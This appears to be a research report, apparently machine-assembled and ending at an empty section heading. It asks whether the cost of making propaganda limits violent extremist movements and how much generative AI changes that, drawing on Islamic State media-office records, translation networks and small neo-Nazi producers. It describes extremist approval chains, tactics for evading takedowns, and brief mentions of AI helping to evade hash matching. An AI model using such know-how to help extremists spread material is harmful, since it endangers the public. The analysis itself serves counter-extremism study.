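# Is making propaganda what holds violent extremist movements back?

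## Setting up the test: the chain from message to recruit

A violent extremist movement is a group or loose network that promotes violence for an ideological cause. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) similarly defines violent extremism as ideologies or actions that justify or promote violence in pursuit of ideological, political or social goals. The label covers very different movements. The Islamic State is a Salafi-jihadist organisation, meaning that it wants to impose a puritanical form of Sunni Islam by force. It seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and now survives as regional branches and scattered sympathisers. Al-Qaeda is its older rival. Neo-Nazi networks often have no leadership, only channels, forums and shared slogans. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) also lists "nihilistic violent extremists", online subcultures that celebrate violence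 but have little political programme, so they fit the definition loosely.

Violent extremist movements all publish propaganda, which draws in recruits and money, frightens opponents and gives isolated sympathisers a sense of belonging. Some of it is official media, material that a group's own media office makes or approves and that carries its brand, such as the Islamic State's weekly newspaper *al-Naba*. The rest comes from supporter outlets, which are unofficial channels or teams of sympathisers that make, translate or repost material without belonging to the media office.

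It is easy to confuse the Islamic State's own output with that of its supporters. ADF Magazine (2026), which covers African security, reports that the Islamic State released a guide in 2023 on using generative AI securely. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (Broekaert and Clarke, 2026) traces an August 2023 article on using ChatGPT safely to an outlet that supports the group but has no official standing. If these are the same document, as the dates suggest, then the magazine's report attributes supporters' work to the organisation itself.

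Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions. It also translates, transcribes speech and clones voices. The large commercial services refuse many extremist requests, but anyone can download an open model and run it where no company sees the request. On 26 May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered 368,944 models that write text, 100,333 that make images from a description, 5,670 that turn text into speech and 1,723 that make video, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Many of those uploads are light alterations of a few originals, so the totals overstate the variety, though a propagandist needs only one model that works.

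Text quality is no longer much of an obstacle. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele et al., 2024) reports a survey experiment in which leading experts rated synthetic paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines and synthetic forum posts in the style of incels, a misogynist online subculture. The fakes scored high for credibility and confused the experts. The experiment measured whether a text looks genuine to a scholar, not whether it persuades a sympathiser.

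### The claim in three premises

The fear that generative AI will widen the reach of these movements rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Material was scarce: movements reached fewer people than they could have because making propaganda took time, money and skill.
2. Generative AI makes material cheap.
3. More material means more reach, and more reach means more recruits.

Baele and Brace (2024) take the alarmed side in *AI Extremism*, arguing that AI solves a problem the terrorism scholar Miron Lakomy had named a year earlier, "the shortage of skilled and dedicated media operatives". Baele states this worry most fully in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 handbook chapter. In this account, AI offsets the main limits on extremist propaganda (time, material resources and skilled staff), multiplies its volume and makes it available in new languages, so it reaches new audiences.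 Baele deliberately exaggerates this account and sets it beside a reassuring one, in which groups that rely on religious or intellectual authority have good reason to use AI sparingly.

Broekaert and Clarke see little evidence so far that AI-assisted propaganda and translation have enlarged audiences, brought in recruits or led more people to violence. CSIS expects AI to make propaganda cheaper and more customised, but adds that extremist messages compete with many others and that most propaganda fails.

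Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, so the disagreement is about the first and third. The first can be true while the third is false. A small neo-Nazi network may lack anyone who can edit video, and may still gain nothing from a hundred new videos if platforms delete its channels within hours. The third premise also combines two claims, one about audience size and one about recruitment, and a bigger audience need not contain more people willing to join.

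Broekaert and Clarke point out, however, that even if better content and more translations win only a handful of new supporters, the consequences can still be lethal. A finding that cheap propaganda raises reach by a few per cent would refute the idea that making propaganda was what held a movement back, but the extra reach could still do harm.

### From making to acting

There are seven stages between a propagandist's idea and a recruit. First, someone writes the article, cuts the video or designs the poster. Someone then translates it if the audience reads another language. Wells (2024) notes in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?* that terrorist groups used to depend on a handful of people for translation, and that their translations were often poor. Next, someone posts the item, which takes working accounts, channels and links.

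The item then has to stay online. Platforms and police carry out takedowns, removing posts, accounts, channels and sometimes whole servers. Hash matching automatically blocks files whose digital fingerprints match those of known banned files. Wells stresses that making content is only the first step, and that storing and sharing it reliably is now difficult on most major platforms, which pushes terrorist groups onto a patchwork of smaller, less regulated services.

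An item that survives still has to reach viewers. Followers of a channel have chosen to see its posts. Other people see the item, if at all, through a recommender feed, a stream of posts that a platform's algorithm picks for each user, such as TikTok's For You page. The viewer then has to believe it, or at least find it appealing and think its makers are genuine. A few of those who believe it join, send money or attack. CSIS observes that exposure to extremist content rarely produces violence automatically.

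AI can affect more than the first two stages. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) collects its participants' expectations of what AI will do for both sides in online safety. It likewise treats extremists' work as a chain of tasks, from persuasive content through recruitment and fundraising to attacks, and finds that AI could help or disrupt most of them. A chatbot that coaches an attacker is a serious matter, but it isn't evidence about whether a shortage of videos was holding the movement back.

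The bottleneck is the stage where expansion raises the final result most, while expanding other stages raises it little. If a factory's packing bench handles fifty boxes an hour, a faster press upstream only builds a pile of boxes in front of the bench. The limit is less strict for propaganda, as a formula for reach shows.

### How reach grows

Reach is how many people see the material. Analysts usually measure it by views, and in views it breaks down like this:

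**reach = items × share that survives × views per surviving item**

Take a group that posts 100 items in a month. Twenty per cent survive long enough to find viewers, and each survivor gets 500 views. Reach is 100 × 0.20 × 500, or 10,000 views. (These numbers are invented, for the arithmetic only.)

Doubling the number of items, the survival rate or the views per item would each double reach, so the formula alone has no bottleneck. Two things make these increases unequal. First, some factors have more room to grow. Survival cannot pass 100%, so a group at 20% can gain at most fivefold there and a group at 80% only a quarter more, whereas a recommender feed can multiply the views of one item a thousandfold. Second, and more important, the three factors affect each other. If a group posts ten times as much, moderators may notice sooner, and followers, who have no more time than before, watch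 less of each item.

Economists have a measure for this. The elasticity of reach is the percentage by which reach grows when the amount of material grows by one per cent. If the elasticity stays constant, reach grows by the growth in material raised to that power:

**growth in reach = (growth in material)^elasticity**

At an elasticity of 1, ten times the material gives ten times the reach. At 0.5 it gives about 3.2 times, and at 0.2 about 1.6 times. At zero the extra material adds no reach.

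Suppose the group with 10,000 views posts 1,000 items instead of 100, while survival falls from 20% to 16% and views per surviving item fall from 500 to 200. Reach rises to 32,000 views, or 3.2 times what it was, which is an elasticity of about 0.5. Both drops are small compared with the tenfold rise in output, but together they leave reach about two thirds lower than the 100,000 views the group would have had if both rates had held.

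The elasticity can be below 0 or above 1. Baele and Brace describe "platform boosting", in which synthetic accounts and posts make a forum look busier than it is and so draw in real people. Where that works, reach could grow faster than the amount of material. More material could also reduce reach, because followers may leave a channel that fills up with junk. An elasticity measured on a ten per cent increase may be too high for a tenfold one, because the first extra videos go to the keenest viewers.

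### Why attention pulls the elasticity below one

In a 1971 essay excerpted by Conversable Economist (2015), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He also argued that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. This second point matters more for propaganda, because AI cuts the cost of writing and translating a sixty-page magazine to almost nothing, but reading it still takes an hour or two.

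How much scarce attention limits the effect of more material depends on the audience. Suppose people divide their views evenly among the items in front of them. In a closed channel where nine items in ten already come from the movement, a tenfold increase in its output raises its share of what members see from 90% to about 99%, a relative gain of a tenth. In a general feed where the movement supplies one item in 100,000, the same increase raises its share almost exactly tenfold. Scarce attention is therefore a strong reason to think that more material will have little effect on existing sympathisers, but on its own a much weaker reason to think the same about strangers.

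Movements face other obstacles in reaching strangers. An algorithm ranks the items in a feed, and most get almost no views. Everyone else has the same tools, so if the other 99,999 items multiply by ten along with the movement's own, its share stays the same.

Recorded music shows how this can happen. The French streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 AI-made tracks a day in early 2025 and about 75,000 a day little more than a year later, according to We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026). Those tracks make up 44% of daily uploads but get only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer considers most of those streams fraudulent, which probably means they come from bots rather than listeners, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. The comparison makes AI tracks look less successful than it should, because streams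 include decades of older songs, against which any batch of new uploads looks small, and because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. The figures therefore partly reflect a platform blocking the stage at which tracks reach new listeners. Platforms also block terrorist material at this stage, and they try harder to do so.

### What cheaper making does for a team

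So far the extra material has arrived from nowhere. In practice a team with limited hours has to produce it, and making is only part of the job. The team also opens accounts, posts, reposts after takedowns, answers messages and vets newcomers. Let output rise until the team's hours run out again. If making takes a share *m* of the hours and becomes ten times cheaper, then

**growth in output = 1 ÷ ((1 − m) + m ÷ 10)**

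Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, a rule for how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If making propaganda is 30% of the work and becomes ten times faster, the whole process runs 1 ÷ (0.70 + 0.03), or 1.37, times as fast. If making it is 70% of the work, the result is 1 ÷ (0.30 + 0.07), or 2.7.

| Share of the team's hours spent on making | Output when making is ten times cheaper | Output when making costs nothing |
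|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 2.70 times | 3.33 times |
| 90% | 5.26 times | 10 times |

The last column shows the maximum possible gain in output. A team that spends 30% of its time making propaganda could raise its output by less than half, even if a machine did that part perfectly and in no time, because the other 70% of the work would remain. The elasticity then determines how much the extra output increases reach. At an elasticity of 0.5, the production-heavy team's 2.7 times the output gives about 1.6 times the reach, and the other team's 1.37 times gives about 1.2.

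The calculation may overstate the gain from AI in some ways and understate it in others. It assumes that an editor with time to spare can do the distributor's job. It also treats generated drafts as finished, although somebody has to check them, and checking may be slow in a movement that cares about doctrine. On the other hand, it holds the team fixed. Baele and Brace observe that people who would never have written anything may now produce material with AI, and the calculation leaves out the hours these newcomers would add. AI may also reduce the remaining work. Broekaert and Clarke quote Adam Hadley, the founder of the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, who warned in July 2025 that AI agents opening tens of thousands of accounts were "not so far away". If agents take over posting as well, posting belongs in *m*, and the team moves down the table.

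### Four tests

The elasticity of propaganda is hard to observe directly because no movement publishes figures on its output and audience. This report examines it indirectly through four questions.

*Is there an unused stock of material?* If a movement has a large archive that its target audience has never seen, making more can hardly be what it needs most. Islamic State supporters still repost old propaganda, such as the group's videos from 2014 to 2016. But the archive has to be usable. A ten-year-old film about a city the group has since lost can't replace a statement on last week's attack, and an Arabic archive is of little use to an audience that reads only Tajik.

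Wars, arrests, purges of accounts and new tools sometimes change one stage of the chain and leave the others alone, so they can help show where the limit lies. For the Islamic State's car bombs, the limit was skilled people. Broekaert and Clarke report that the bombs' quality fell towards the end of the Battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died. If losing video editors cut a movement's audience in the same way, that would be the alarmed side's best evidence that production is the limit. If the audience barely changed when the editors were lost but collapsed when a platform purged the channels, the limit was further down the chain.

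*Where do groups put their effort?* People who want reach have a motive to spend their time where an extra hour adds the most reach. Broekaert and Clarke describe supporters who keep copies of texts on many small hosting sites in case moderators remove them, run their own chat server, and use automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram to amplify content and bring sympathisers together. All of this is distribution work, which suggests that distribution limits these groups more than production does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because habits and internal politics also affect how groups spend their time, and outsiders see reposting far more easily than they see somebody editing a video alone at home.

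One test is whether a movement adopts an easier way to make propaganda when one becomes available. A movement short of material should be quick to use free AI tools that produce it. Most of the AI-generated content around the Islamic State has come from supporters rather than official accounts, according to the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), an academic research network. The official restraint is consistent with the media office having enough material, but there are other possible explanations. Sympathisers have argued over whether their religion permits these tools, and a careful propagandist may fear that a commercial chatbot keeps records. If a movement does not adopt the tools, that is therefore only weak evidence that production is not what holds it back. Wide adoption with no growth in the audience would be much stronger evidence, because analysts could see what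 followed a real increase in production.

### Errors that recur

The most common mistake is to count only the AI-generated content that researchers happen to find. Researchers see only the channels they have managed to enter, and only after moderators have removed some of the content. Synthetic newsreaders are easy to spot, but almost nobody can spot a competent machine translation, and Broekaert and Clarke found that supporters who translated with chatbots often did not mention it. A collection of striking AI images is therefore weak evidence of how much generated content a movement puts out. The share of its posts that contain generated content is a better measure. GNET cites an analysis of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities, in which about 2% featured generated content between January and May 2025. This figure still depends on somebody recognising the generated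 posts.

View totals can overstate how many people a campaign reached. Baele and Brace report a campaign for the Islamist preacher Muhammad Qasim that made heavy use of deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings of real people. Its three most common hashtags had gathered more than 540 million views on TikTok, which they take as a sign of real impact. They may be right, but the total includes every video that carries the hashtags, including those made without AI, and it counts a person who watched forty clips forty times. The campaign also used many fake accounts, which can generate views themselves. The number of people who saw a Qasim deepfake could be ten or a hundred times smaller than the total, and we can't tell from the total alone.

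Another error is to credit one cause when several changed together. In its best years as a propagandist, the Islamic State had a large and skilled media operation, but it also governed cities, had a war to film, and published on platforms that had not yet built moderation teams. Within a few years it lost most of this. Recruitment rose and fell with the videos, the territory and the open platforms alike, so an analyst cannot tell from the recruitment curve alone which of them mattered. The useful evidence comes from cases where one factor changed and the others did not.

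The last mistake, which sceptics are prone to, is treating the making and spreading of propaganda as separate problems. Wells warns that generative AI may let terrorists evade hash matching, which detects copies of previously identified files. Daepp, Cuevas and Ness (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied political persuasion in India and Taiwan, not violent extremism, and also found that AI helped its users evade detection by people and algorithms, as well as work across languages and formats. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* raises the possibility that entertaining posts that break no rules could lead viewers to more extreme communities.

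In the formula, cheaper production can therefore raise the share of items that survives as well as the number made. If cheap variants raise survival from 20% to 40% for the group with 100 items and 500 views per surviving item, its reach doubles from 10,000 views to 20,000, even though it has no new message and its followers haven't asked for more videos.

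## Counting what the material cost to make

No violent extremist movement is known to have run a bigger media operation than the Islamic State did between 2014 and 2018. Defectors have described the staff, US forces captured some of the office paperwork, and informants in eastern Syria reported on the last media offices while they were still working. It is therefore the best case for estimating *m*, the share of a team's hours that goes into making propaganda. It should also be the most favorable case for the alarmed side, because if making propaganda was ever a heavy burden, it was for this group.

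### Staff and pay

The fullest account of the ISIS media staff is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The ISIS Media Machine*, which carries a Washington Post investigation from late 2015. More than a dozen defectors and members talked to the Post, and the most detailed testimony came from seven men whom Morocco had jailed when they returned from Syria. They described hundreds of videographers, producers and editors, many of them foreigners who had worked for news channels or technology companies. Senior media officials had the same rank as military commanders.

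One of the seven, a cameraman who called himself Abu Hajer al Maghribi, earned $700 a month, seven times a typical fighter's pay. The group also gave him a four-wheel-drive car and a villa with a garden. Before his first assignment he had two months of military training and one month of training in filming, mixing footage and interviewing. The salary figure comes from one man. Security officials sat in on most of these conversations, which probably led the prisoners to play down what they had done.

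According to *From Battlefront to Cyberspace* (Almohammad and Winter, 2019), the operation released nearly 1,000 items a month at its peak. If "hundreds" of staff means at least 200, each produced at most five items a month on average, and most items were small. For *Communication Breakdown*, Milton (2016) collected just over 9,000 official visual items from January 2015 to August 2016. About nine in ten were photographs, published singly or in sets that averaged eight. The collection also included 875 videos, roughly 44 a month, with an average length of 8 minutes 37 seconds.

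Producing five photographs a month would not fill a working week, so the staff must have spent most of their time on something else. Some of it went on the newspaper and the radio station, and some on filming more than anyone could use, as when the group sent ten cameramen to record the massacre of some 160 captured Syrian soldiers. A good deal went on distribution inside the territory, where media workers ran street kiosks, held public screenings and handed out discs and flash drives. The group's forerunner in Iraq had also distributed media on a large scale. Zach Schenk, who wrote the part of Milton's report on the forerunner's captured papers, mentions a monthly report from one media bureau that recorded the purchase of almost 500,000 CDs.

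### Five stages, and who had to say yes

Two studies from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, trace how a piece of propaganda moves through the system. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Milton 2018) uses 13 internal documents, mostly instructions from the central media office to its provincial branches, that US forces seized in Afghanistan in 2016 and 2017. Almohammad and Winter relied on six informants in eastern Syria, who took covert notes, photographed memos and held 41 conversations with active members during the first nine months of 2018. They discarded everything from a seventh, who had repeatedly misled them. Their account covers one shrinking enclave in its last year, and the details about its top council come from a single informant.

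They divide the work into pre-production, production, assessment and approval, editing, and publication.

Pre-production mostly involved getting approval. A Media Judiciary Committee of eight members chose the themes, the events to cover and the format, and supplied the religious justification. A Media Council, also of eight, ranked above it and made the final decisions. The media offices and the Council did not communicate directly. If an office wanted to depart from the guidelines, its liaison took a request to the Committee, which negotiated terms and passed them to the Council. The Council's answer came back by the same route.

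Production began when the Council set a date. A security office then passed the order to the media office that would do the filming. On sensitive shoots, such as those with senior leaders, security officers met the crew on location, watched it work and took the footage away. Crews on ordinary shoots sent their footage to the security staff by satellite internet and kept a copy to hand over later.

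All of it ended up at the Information Bank, an archive that the group kept off the internet. Footage that arrived online apparently went onto memory cards or flash drives, which someone carried to the Bank by hand. One team there rejected whatever was too poor in quality or didn't fit the brief. Another removed anything that might identify a leader or locate a base, and filed both the raw and the cleaned copies. The group had reason to be careful, because in 2017 its central media office had reprimanded the Raqqa branch over an unreleased video that gave away snipers' positions. The Bank then issued the footage to a media office with a file number, editing instructions and a deadline.

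Editing, which included montage, graphics and layout, was the stage most like media work elsewhere. The head of the editors' office approved the finished item, and a liaison took it to the Committee, which could send it back for changes. It then went to the Council. After filming, an item therefore went through five checks, two at the Bank and one each by the head of the office, the Committee and the Council. Almohammad and Winter could not establish whether every item went through all of this or only videos and texts. At the 2015 pace, the full procedure would have sent the Council more than thirty items a day, so a lighter check for photographs seems likely.

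A digital team in a different place published the material, because the media offices had to stay offline. One informant also described helpers in Lebanon, Britain, Germany and Sweden who kept posting new links as platforms removed the old ones.

Distant branches had a quicker route, which the documents Milton studied describe as three private chat rooms, one for reviewing drafts, one for publishing and one for discussion. The central committee still had to approve an item before release. The same documents include advice to media workers to "avoid innovation because it is mostly the main cause of mistakes".

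### How much of this could AI do?

Generative AI is good at the same tasks as the Islamic State's editors, but it is of little use to the people who handled security, transport and approval.

| Stage | What people did | What generative AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-production | Choose themes, justify them, get permission | Drafts of scripts and proposals |
| Production | Reach the event, film it, guard the crew | Illustrations and narration, but no footage of real events |
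| Assessment | Check quality, remove secrets, carry and file footage | Some sorting and cataloguing |
| Editing | Cut, design, add sound and text, win three approvals | Most of the cutting, design, sound and text |
| Publication | Run accounts, post, replace dead links | Captions and variants |

Nobody has found a record of the hours worked, so any figure for the share of hours is a judgement. The closest thing to one is a marking scheme among Milton's documents. Each month the central office scored its branches' videos out of 100, with 30 marks for the idea and script, 30 for the filming and 40 for the editing and effects. For one month in spring 2016 it marked 34 videos, giving 14 of them 70 or more and rating two "weak". AI could help with up to 70 of the 100 marks. But the marks measure what the office valued in a finished film, and leave out the hours spent escorting, couriering, checking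 and waiting.

A reasonable guess is that making in the broad sense, including filming, took about half of the work on an item, and that the part AI could take over took 20% to 40%. If that part took a tenth of the work, output would rise to between 1.2 and 1.6 times its previous level. Leaving out the guards and couriers, on the grounds that they would have been on the payroll anyway, might raise the share to 60%. Output would then a little more than double, which is still far short of a tenfold increase.

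The weak point in this estimate is that the Islamic State chose its own rules. Airstrikes and spies forced some of the secrecy on it, but it chose to have both a committee and a council above the committee. A group desperate for more videos could have quickly dropped one of them. The Islamic State kept both into 2018, when it had lost almost all its territory and its output was a fraction of the peak. That is decent evidence that its leaders cared more about controlling the message than about producing more propaganda.

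Supporter outlets have no such hierarchy. In January 2018 Jade Parker and Charlie Winter wrote in Lawfare that supporters were making more content than ever, including videos, commentary and translations, as the official propagandists' capacity shrank. The results were mixed. Most of a sympathiser's work is making the material, so a tool that makes this ten times cheaper changes much more for them than for an official outlet.

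### Running out of things to film

The official media depended on events for its material. The central office wanted coverage of battles first and told branches not to miss any. It also wanted coverage of courts, mosques, road repairs, water and electricity, and it accepted reports on snowfall and rising rivers. After the group took the Iraqi city of Ramadi in May 2015, nine branches released coverage of celebrations within a week. The longest photo report Milton collected is a 68-picture tour of a market.

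The group released fewer pictures as it lost territory. The first three figures below come from Milton's 2016 report, and the last comes from his later count in *Down, but Not Out* (Milton 2018). Both counts cover only official videos and photographs.

| Month | Official visual items released |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | 249 |
| August 2015 (peak) | 761 |
| August 2016 | 194 |
| June 2018 | 44 |

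The later count puts the August 2015 peak at 754, a trivial revision, and the decline by June 2018 at 94%. Almohammad and Winter report that Aaron Zelin and Charlie Winter, who built their own archives, also found a net decline that roughly matched the loss of territory. The peak of nearly 1,000 is higher than Milton's because Milton's count leaves out text, audio and the Amaq news agency. The group has never acknowledged Amaq as its own, though the captured papers list it among the official institutions.

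The subject matter changed along with the volume. In the first quarter of 2015, 53% of the items in Milton's later count were about something other than fighting, and three years later 15% were. A group that has lost its towns can't photograph their markets. It could now generate a picture of a market, but the original photographs were meant to show that the markets existed.

Lost territory was only one cause of the drop in 2018. *ISIS's media network*, by the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, an Israeli research centre, attributes the drop mainly to the collapse of the Islamic State and the loss of money that came with it. Milton adds airstrikes, pressure from platforms and possibly a decision to lie low. He also counted about 100 media workers whose deaths the group announced between July 2015 and June 2018, 20 of them in the first quarter of 2016.

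Those deaths are the closest this case comes to the evidence the alarmed side needs, which is a movement suddenly losing skilled people but carrying on. *Cracks in the Online Caliphate* (Lakomy, 2017) found that the propaganda's quality and coverage declined, and that editing mistakes, once very rare, appeared in high-profile videos. AI tools could have fixed some of those mistakes.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Output rose again in the last months of 2016, after the worst quarter for deaths, and stayed up until February 2017. During those months the group was losing Mosul, its largest city, in a battle that began in October 2016 and gave the surviving cameramen plenty of combat to film. The monthly counts can't prove that the battle caused the rebound, but a smaller staff seems to have produced more during the battle than a larger staff did during a lull in the fighting.

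### The quarrel over the decline

Ali Fisher, who studies jihadist networks, rejected the idea of a decline. In Online Jihad's *ISIS* (2018), he objected that researchers had been adding up photographs, videos and newspapers as if they were the same thing. He argued that video production, measured in minutes, peaked at the end of 2016 and was rising again in late 2017, just before Parker and Winter announced a "full-fledged collapse". An earlier post, Online Jihad's *How 6th Graders would see through decliner logic and Coalition Information Operations* (2018), predicted that the slump would be temporary. BBC Monitoring then found 48% more content in January 2018 than in the month before.

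Fisher was right about the unit of measurement and that the late-2017 slump was not the end. Milton's own figures support him on length. The average official video grew from about six minutes in early 2015 to sixteen and a half in early 2018, so the group could have released 64% fewer videos with the same total footage.

Total running time fell even though individual films got longer. Milton's first collection held about 140 hours of video over twenty months, or seven hours a month. In June 2018 the group released 44 visual items of all kinds. If 19% of those were videos, the highest share Milton found in any month, the group released eight films, which would run for a little over two hours at that year's typical length. June 2018 was the worst month in the series and came just after Fisher's post, so the comparison is unfair to him, but a fall of about two thirds leaves a wide margin for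 that. Fisher's upward trend also depends on starting in 2013, before the group had taken most of its territory, and he concedes that his straight lines fit the data badly.

The choice of unit also affects estimates of the labour involved. A photograph takes a minute to make, while a fifteen-minute film may take weeks. Counting items makes August 2015 look like a feat of mass production, when most of what came out was snapshots. Counting minutes of running time reflects the labour better, but it is no better at measuring reach, because a follower who sees a sixteen-minute film in his channel has one item to watch and may give up after two minutes. An estimate of the elasticity of reach has to fix its unit first. Otherwise, a group that replaces thirty photographs with one film will seem to have cut its output by 97% if items are counted and increased it if minutes are counted.

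### Output and attacks

If the volume of propaganda had mattered a great deal, it should have visibly affected what sympathisers did. Rosenblatt, Winter and Basra (2019), in *Islamic State Propaganda and Attacks*, compared all the group's official propaganda from 2016 with the completed, failed and disrupted plots in Europe that year. They found no strong and predictable correlation. Output did not regularly rise before or after attacks, and attacks did not regularly rise after leadership statements.

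2016 was a good year to study because official output varied widely during the year. But plots can take months to prepare, so a slow effect of propaganda would be hard to see in a single year of data. Attacks are also rare and extreme, so extra material could bring a movement thousands of viewers and hundreds of donors without causing any more attacks in Europe.

Cremin and Popescu (2022), in *The Links Between ISIS Propaganda and Terrorist Attacks*, found that propaganda predicted attacks, but only in countries that the group had already called out for their airstrikes. That fits the earlier null result fairly well. Rosenblatt and his colleagues concluded that researchers should look at the content of propaganda and not just its volume. Naming an enemy is part of the content, and a group can do it in one speech.

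Milton's 2016 report discusses foreign fighters instead. More than 40,000 people had travelled to fight in Iraq and Syria by then, though not all for the Islamic State. He doubted that so many would have come without social media. He called it "uncertain" whether they would have come if the group had posted 1,000 images instead of 9,000, and he thought the run of conquests in the summer of 2014 mattered much more. Later figures give his view some support. By April 2016 the Pentagon estimated that arrivals of foreign fighters had fallen by 90%, while the media offices were still releasing at least 194 visual items a month. Defeats and tighter borders are more likely explanations for the drop than a shortage of images.

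### One editor, a few friends, a helmet camera

Movements that control no state have produced influential material with very few people. In 2010 al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, which is based in Yemen, launched *Inspire*, a glossy English-language magazine of interviews, religious argument and attack instructions. Its editor was Samir Khan, a young American who had run a jihadist blog from his parents' home in North Carolina. In September 2011 a US drone strike killed Khan and the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, the magazine's best-known contributor. The next two issues came out in May 2012.

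Losing one skilled man therefore delayed the magazine by about seven months. That was a real setback, and it shows how few skilled people the magazine had. But the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013 took their bomb instructions from *Inspire*'s first issue, which was nearly three years old. The branch published 17 issues between 2010 and 2017, and with today's tools it could probably have published one a month. The extra issues would probably have added little to the Boston plot.

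Terrorgram was a neo-Nazi network of Telegram channels whose core members published manuals and celebrated past attackers as saints. A handful of people wrote, designed, narrated and edited everything on home computers. In October 2022 a gunman who had thanked Terrorgram in his manifesto killed two people outside a gay bar in Bratislava. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged two alleged Terrorgram leaders, Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, with 15 counts that included soliciting hate crimes and soliciting the murder of federal officials. A Slovak court had already jailed another prominent member, Pavol Beňadik.

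Attackers who film themselves need even less to make propaganda. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 wore a helmet camera and streamed the attack on Facebook for about 17 minutes. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and almost everyone else who has seen the video saw a copy. He did no editing, and the video spread because of the crime it showed, which software can't supply.

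Limited skill made these producers' work slower and less polished, but it did not stop them from starting or keep their material from inspiring violence. But these are the cases that everyone has heard of. A neo-Nazi group in which nobody could lay out a page or edit a video left nothing for researchers to find, so a list of famous small producers will always make it look as if skill hardly mattered. Baele and Brace's point about newcomers applies to these missing groups. The famous cases show that a movement needs only one or two capable people, and that their work stays useful for years.

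### What a payroll measures

A large staff is weak evidence that propaganda was hard to make. The Islamic State claimed to be a state and wanted to look like one, so its directorates for health and for mosques had their own media teams to record their work. Almohammad and Winter's informants rated these teams' skills below those of the regular media offices. The size of the teams reflected the directorates' ambitions, and easier editing would not have made them smaller.

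Media jobs were also rewards. Rulers give villas, cars and rank to people they want to keep, and camera work was safer than the front line, at least until airstrikes began to target media workers. When a group hands out jobs and equipment, some of both is misused. The group's forerunners in Iraq made photographers file weekly reports on the cameras and tripods they needed, and Schenk thinks one purpose may have been to catch people who sold them.

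High pay seems to be better evidence of scarce skills than headcount, but it may also have bought silence, since media workers knew faces, names and the locations of offices. If scarce skill had set the pay, the money should have gone to editors with years of television experience, but the only salary on record belonged to a cameraman whom the group had trained in a month.

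## Checking whether language was the gap

If a shortage of material holds these movements back, the shortage is more likely to be in translation than in filming or editing. An extra Arabic video for people who already follow an Arabic channel competes with everything else on that channel, while a Bengali version has little competition because most Bengali speakers could not follow the original. In the formula for reach, views per item among Bengali speakers start close to zero, so the first translations could raise reach almost in proportion to their number, an elasticity near 1.

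For that to be right, large audiences must have lacked material they could understand, and they must have started watching once somebody supplied it.

### Who did the translating

The Islamic State launched a foreign-language outlet, al-Hayat Media, in May 2014, a few weeks before it declared its caliphate. *New ISIS Media Company Addresses English German and French Speaking Westerners*, from MEMRI, an American organisation that monitors Middle Eastern media, shows the outlet's Twitter accounts in English, German and French. Supporters later took over most of the foreign-language work. Halummu, a supporter outlet that translates into English, has been running since at least 2016. By 2022, supporter outlets dominated the group's online presence, and those that specialised in translation played a leading role, according to *Online Jihadist Propaganda* (2023), an annual review by Europol, the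 EU's police agency.

In 2023 Halummu and others formed a coalition called Fursan al-Tarjuma (Knights of Translation), promising a single source for translations of Islamic State media. *The Islamic State Somalia Propaganda Coalitions Regional Language Push* counts 15 member groups working in at least 18 languages, and says supporters formed the coalition after months of joint work. *The Shadow Clerics Behind Islamist Propaganda*, published by the Middle East Forum, a think tank that campaigns against Islamism, counts 14 groups and says the Islamic State itself set it up. The first account is more detailed, and if it is right, the Islamic State got translations into those languages from people it did not have to pay. Two years later, *Teenage Terrorists and the Digital Ecosystem of the Islamic State*, by Moustafa Ayad of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, tied only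 ten outlets to the coalition, either because it had shrunk or because he counted differently.

Al-Azaim, an outlet linked to the Islamic State's Khorasan branch, which is based in Afghanistan, writes for particular audiences in Pashto, Uzbek, Tajik, Kyrgyz and Dari or Persian, as well as translating. Since February 2022 it has also published an English magazine that often addresses Muslims in India.

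Al-Qaeda's supporters were trying to catch up. In November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, GNET described their Islamic Translation Centre, which covered 29 languages with the help of volunteers, many of them in India. GNET has also described Ala Nahjen, an Islamic State supporter outlet with identical rooms in nine languages on the messaging app Element. The I'lam Foundation, which ran websites for translated Islamic State material, was publishing in more than thirty languages when police took down servers in four countries in 2024, according to the news site The Record.

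| Network | Who ran it | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| al-Hayat Media | Islamic State media office | English, German and French at launch |
| al-Azaim | Outlet linked to the Khorasan branch | At least 6 |
| Ala Nahjen | Islamic State supporters | 9 |
| Fursan al-Tarjuma | Coalition of Islamic State supporters | At least 18 |
| Islamic Translation Centre | Al-Qaeda supporters | 29 |
| I'lam Foundation | Islamic State supporters | More than 30 |

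These lists overlap, and a single channel with a handful of posts can be enough to put a language on one of them. They also don't show how much of the material people translated. But they make it hard to argue that movements needed machine translation to publish in the major languages.

### How fast and how good

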